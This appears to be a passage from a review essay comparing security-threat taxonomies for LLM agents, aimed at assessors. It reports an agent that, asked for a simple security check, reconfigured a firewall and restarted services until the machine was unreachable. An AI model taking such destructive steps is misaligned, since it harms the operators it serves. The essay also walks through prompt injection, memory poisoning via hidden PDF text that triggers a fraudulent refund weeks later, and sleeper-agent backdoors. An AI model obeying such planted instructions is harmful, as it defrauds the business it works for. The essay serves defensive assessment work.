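OpenClaw's messaging connections had a recurring fault: they recognized permitted senders by details that a sender could change, so a stranger might pass as someone allowed to give orders. The model could then follow a clear request without making any mistake. The survey's source axis has no category for faults in the software that decides who may supply the input and what happens to the output.

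The 2.3% comes from advisories, which record reported flaws rather than attacks, so it doesn't mean that attacks through material the model reads are rare. *Auditable Agents* (2026) also notes that OpenClaw's security policy excludes prompt injection unless it gets past a security boundary, which probably keeps many such attacks out of the count. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examined a different sample, 162 relevant Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw. It found repeated failures to separate trusted from untrusted parts of the system, which points to the same wider problem rather than to unrelated bugs.

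The survey's list of threats also has a gap. Deng and colleagues describe a request for a simple security check that led OpenClaw to change the firewall and restart services until nobody could reach the machine. No attacker was involved, so the source is the model, and the impact is security/safety. But none of the three model flaws in the table fits. The agent took a series of steps that each seemed reasonable, without necessarily stating anything false.

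An assessor can cover much of this by adding two questions to the first step. What can the agent do without asking, and with whose permissions? Who can add instructions or code to it, and who checks them? For OpenClaw, the answer to the first question depends on its settings. Some commands run inside a container, while others run directly on the computer with full access to its files.

A broad permission isn't always a defect. *Auditable Agents* reports an automated scan of OpenClaw that produced 680 findings. The software classed 615 of them as likely false alarms, most of which concerned powers that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose. The person deploying the agent has to decide whether the powers a scanner lists are acceptable for the job.

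## How to choose between this taxonomy and others

Gan and colleagues present their taxonomy as an improvement on two earlier ones. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts risks by module: input, language model, toolchain and output. Its toolchain module covers the software libraries and hardware a system runs on, as well as the external tools it calls. *AI Agents Under Threat* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2024; a separate work from *Taming OpenClaw*) starts from four "knowledge gaps": unpredictable multi-step user inputs, complex internal execution, varying operating environments, and interactions with untrusted external entities.

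### The two counterexamples

Gan et al. argue that both schemes mishandle threats that cross modules or stages. Their first example is privacy leakage, which they say begins in the language model but happens at the output. But Cui and colleagues open their paper with privacy leakage and attribute it to three modules, each with its own remedy: guarding the input against hostile prompts, training the model to protect privacy, and fixing vulnerable tools. They also mention a bug in an open-source library that exposed ChatGPT users' chat histories. That leak belongs in their toolchain module, whereas Gan et al.'s source axis has no category for software faults.

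The second example, goal hijacking, works better. Cui and colleagues place it in the input module, which they describe as the part that receives users' requests, but they add that the hijacking text can also sit in a web page the system retrieves. Deng and colleagues have a similar difficulty with indirect prompt injection. They discuss it under perception, which they link to the gap about user inputs, but also give it as an example of the gap about untrusted entities. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which reuses the four gaps, puts goal hijacking in the first and indirect injection in the fourth, whereas both are problematic inputs under the source axis.

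Gan et al. describe Deng et al.'s four gaps as stages, which is only partly fair. Deng et al. do write about attacks "at various stages" of an agent's workflow. But Gan et al. summarize the third gap as the stage of action in the environment, whereas Deng et al. put an agent's tool calls under the second gap and use the third for differences between the places where an agent is developed and run. Deng et al. also don't limit every attack to one category. Their overview table lists Agent Smith, an attack in which one jailbroken agent infects others, under both perception and agent-to-agent interaction.

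Gan et al. could also have compared their work with a third survey, *The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which had covered much of the same material by July 2024, four months before their preprint. In their introduction, Gan et al. count only two earlier surveys of agent security and present their case studies as an advance on previous work. He, Zhu and colleagues already had case studies, but theirs follow fictional residents of a virtual town. The four case studies in Gan et al. still added something because they examine published agents.

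He et al. separate threats that an agent inherits from its language model, such as hallucination and jailbreaking, from threats specific to agents. They divide the second group into knowledge poisoning, functional manipulation (misuse of the agent's tools and interfaces) and output manipulation. This distinction is useful for someone who has already reviewed the model and wants to know what threats the agent adds.

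### Newer schemes

Kexin Chu's *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* places each attack in one of seven layers. The first five are the foundation model, the agent's reasoning, its memory, its tools and its coordination with other agents. The sixth is the ecosystem of packages and servers the agent depends on, and the seventh is governance, which includes logs and accountability. A second axis records the delay between planting an attack and the harm it does:

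- **Instantaneous:** both happen within one call to the model.
- **Session-persistent:** the harm comes later in the same session.
- **Cross-session:** the attacker's material enters lasting memory and does harm in a later session.
- **Not bounded by sessions:** a dormant payload sits in the model's weights until a trigger sets it off, or the agent's behaviour drifts without any payload.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, by Heewon Baek and colleagues, uses four sets of labels instead of a grid. The labels record which part of the system an attack affects, which boundary it crosses, which security property it violates, and in which agent architectures researchers have tested it. A threat can have several labels from each set. The labels distinguish two experiments that both concern the boundary between agents. In one, an attacker altered messages to change the agents' answers,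 which violated the integrity of the agents' goals. In the other, an agent extracted personal data that only another agent held, which violated confidentiality. A missing architecture label means only that Baek and colleagues recorded no test on that architecture.

Practitioners have a simpler option in the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of risks that the security nonprofit OWASP published in December 2025. The risks include memory and context poisoning. OWASP also keeps an older top ten for LLM applications in general.

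### One delayed attack in seven schemes

Chu gives an example that would suit the kitchenware shop. A customer-support agent reads a PDF attached to a complaint about a late refund. Tiny text in the PDF leads the agent to remember a rule to approve any refund over $500 for a certain customer without checking. The agent answers the complaint normally. Six weeks later, in another session, it retrieves the rule and pays a fraudulent refund of $2,000, so neither session's log records the whole attack.

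The example is invented, but researchers have carried out the first step of such attacks, planting false memories, on test agents. Chu cites MINJA, which does this through ordinary queries, without direct access to the memory store. Its 98.2% success rate measures how often the false memories were injected. Chu argues elsewhere that tests should measure what the agent does in later sessions, since it may store a bad memory and never act on it.

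Chu classifies this kind of attack directly. The other placements in the table apply each scheme's definitions to it.

| Scheme | Where the refund attack goes | Information kept | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues | Problematic input; security/safety; goal hijacking (or backdoor, if it has a hidden trigger) | The attacker worked through text; the kind of harm | The delay; where to stop the attack |
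| Cui and colleagues | Input module, under goal hijacking | Hostile text entered the system | The role of memory, which has no module of its own; the delay |
| Deng and colleagues | Perception for the hidden text; agent-to-memory interaction for the stored rule | Both halves of the attack | The link between the halves; the delay |
| He and colleagues | Agent-specific threat; knowledge poisoning | The agent adds this risk to those of the model | Whether the attacker poisoned training data or a knowledge base; the delay |
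| Chu | Tool layer, then memory layer; cross-session | The components involved; the delay | The kind of harm, which Chu notes separately |
| Baek and colleagues | Memory and knowledge; agent–environment boundary; integrity of state and knowledge | The route in, the part affected and the property violated | The order of events; the delay |
| OWASP's agentic list | Memory and context poisoning | A familiar name for the risk | The route and the delay, if one records only the name |

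The delay determines how long the shop needs to keep logs and which ones to compare. An investigator who checks only the session with the fraudulent refund will see the agent follow what looks like an ordinary stored rule.

### Finding the place for a defence

Chu objects that sorting threats by type of attack does not show a designer where to put a defence. For example, an input distortion calculated to fool the model and a poisoned document in its memory might both count as "adversarial inputs", but the first calls for changes to the model and the second for controls on what enters memory. Chu finds the same problem in OWASP's older list, where "prompt injection" covers three attacks that each belong to a different layer.

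Chu doesn't cite Gan and colleagues, but the objection applies to their source axis, which puts both of those attacks under problematic inputs. The rows of their table separate the two, but a row can still be broad. The goal hijacking row includes the note in the order form, a poisoned tool description and the stored refund rule. To prevent all three, the shop would have to control who writes order notes, vet its tools and check what its agent remembers.

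The feature map partly addresses the objection, since a designer worried about goal hijacking can look up the work on memory or tools. But every feature has a tick, so the map doesn't show which to prioritize. It also doesn't distinguish an attack that works immediately from one that waits six weeks.

Chu supports the layered approach with a theorem. Let X_i be the data that a defence at layer i can read, and suppose an attack changes only the data at some other layer. The distribution of X_i is then the same with or without the attack, so

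Pr(alert | attack) = Pr(alert | no attack).

This means the defence can't detect the attack, which follows almost directly from the assumption that the attack leaves layer i unchanged. The refund rule doesn't meet that assumption for every layer, because it is first text in a PDF, then an entry in memory, then part of the model's prompt. A defence at any of those points might catch it. Chu acknowledges that dangerous attacks often cross layers, and the theorem is least informative about those attacks.

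The practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. Against cross-session poisoning, Chu recommends limiting who can write to memory, recording where each entry came from, requiring several sources to agree before the agent stores something, and ranking retrieved entries by trust. These measures are more specific than Gan and colleagues' defences against goal hijacking, which mostly concern how the model handles text after receiving it.

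The newer schemes leave out some problems that the survey covers. Chu excludes bias and toxicity in models that aren't part of agents, and none of the 32 threat families in Baek and colleagues is bias or hallucination. These omissions are reasonable for surveys of security, but neither scheme would prompt an assessor to check whether the shop's agent grants refunds more readily to customers who write fluent English. Gan and colleagues have a row for this problem. Deng and colleagues also discuss biased training data, and Cui and colleagues discuss biased and untruthful output.

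The schemes also differ on attacks against the model itself. Chu puts jailbreaking, model extraction and backdoors in the foundation layer, whereas Baek and colleagues include such attacks only if they involve something specific to agents. Someone responsible for both the model and the agent would find more relevant threats in Chu or in Gan et al.

### What researchers still don't test

Gan et al. end the preprint by proposing research on data, methods and policy. The 2026 surveys give some idea of what remains to be done in each area.

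There is still little test data on delayed attacks. None of the ten benchmarks that Chu reviewed covers harm in a later session, dormant backdoors or gradual drift. Chu's conclusion that nobody can measure progress against these threats goes too far. Baek and colleagues describe AgentLAB, a 2026 benchmark outside Chu's ten, with 644 attack cases in 28 environments. Its memory-poisoning test plants malicious memories in one phase and exploits them in a later scenario. The *MemoryDojo* study also tracked a planted instruction into later sessions.

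Baek and colleagues looked closely at 22 studies that attacked agents, only seven of which tested a defence. Sixteen of the studies and ten of their 11 benchmarks used single agents, so the results may not carry over to multi-agent systems like ChatDev.

Baek and colleagues also warn that "attack success" can mean changing the model's response, changing the agent's goal, state or chosen action, or causing a real effect outside the agent. In the refund case, storing the false rule would be the second kind of success, and paying the $2,000 would be the third. Chu adds that evaluations of defences rarely report false alarms. A defence that stops 95% of attacks is of little use if it also flags 40% of the agent's legitimate actions.

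Chu points to a gap in the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't specify which steps of a 30-step plan a person must be able to check. Most agents also fall outside that requirement because the Act doesn't list agents as a high-risk category.

Both surveys' counts have limits. Baek and colleagues included only studies with released code, data or other materials, and they stress that their figures describe this sample rather than the whole field. Chu sorted all 116 papers alone, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. Only nine of Chu's 144 placements, or 6.3%, combine one of the top three layers with one of the two longest delays. This share stayed below 9% when Chu randomly changed some placements, but that test wouldn't reveal a consistent bias in Chu's judgement.

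Chu's count of undefended areas is less reliable. Seven of the 28 combinations of layer and delay have no defence, and Chu reports documented attacks in three of them. But Chu's own coding places an experiment on "sleeper agents", models whose hidden behaviour survived safety training, in two of the other four.

### Which scheme for which job

Later surveys have paid the taxonomy limited attention. Chu's comparison table and Baek et al.'s both include Deng et al.'s survey but omit Gan et al.'s, which Singh et al. mention in passing. This doesn't show that the taxonomy is poor, since some omissions may be oversights. Chu's references, for example, credit Deng et al.'s survey to "Wang et al." But anyone who uses Gan et al.'s categories can expect to have to explain them to colleagues who know another scheme.

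The survey is a good choice for organizing research on both models and agents, especially when the work must cover bias and hallucination as well as attacks. It also suits a first review of an agent, provided the assessor adds questions about permissions and outside code.

For an agent with lasting memory, Chu's layers and time classes are more useful for choosing defences and deciding which logs to keep. A researcher comparing experiments would do better to use the labels from Baek and colleagues and add a note on the attacker's access and how long the effect lasted. OWASP's agentic list is a convenient checklist for a security team that needs shared names for risks more than a theory of them.

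The older schemes still have narrower uses. The scheme by Cui and colleagues draws attention to ordinary software faults, such as the library bug behind the ChatGPT leak. A team that has already reviewed a model can use the scheme by He and colleagues to extend that review to the agent built on it. The four gaps described by Deng and colleagues are worth knowing mainly because later surveys build on them.

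An assessor can also combine schemes. For the refund attack, one line in a risk register could read: "goal hijacking through a customer's PDF; security/safety; stored in memory; harm in a later session." The first two entries come from Gan and colleagues, except for the route (the customer's PDF), which the assessor adds. The last two come from Chu.
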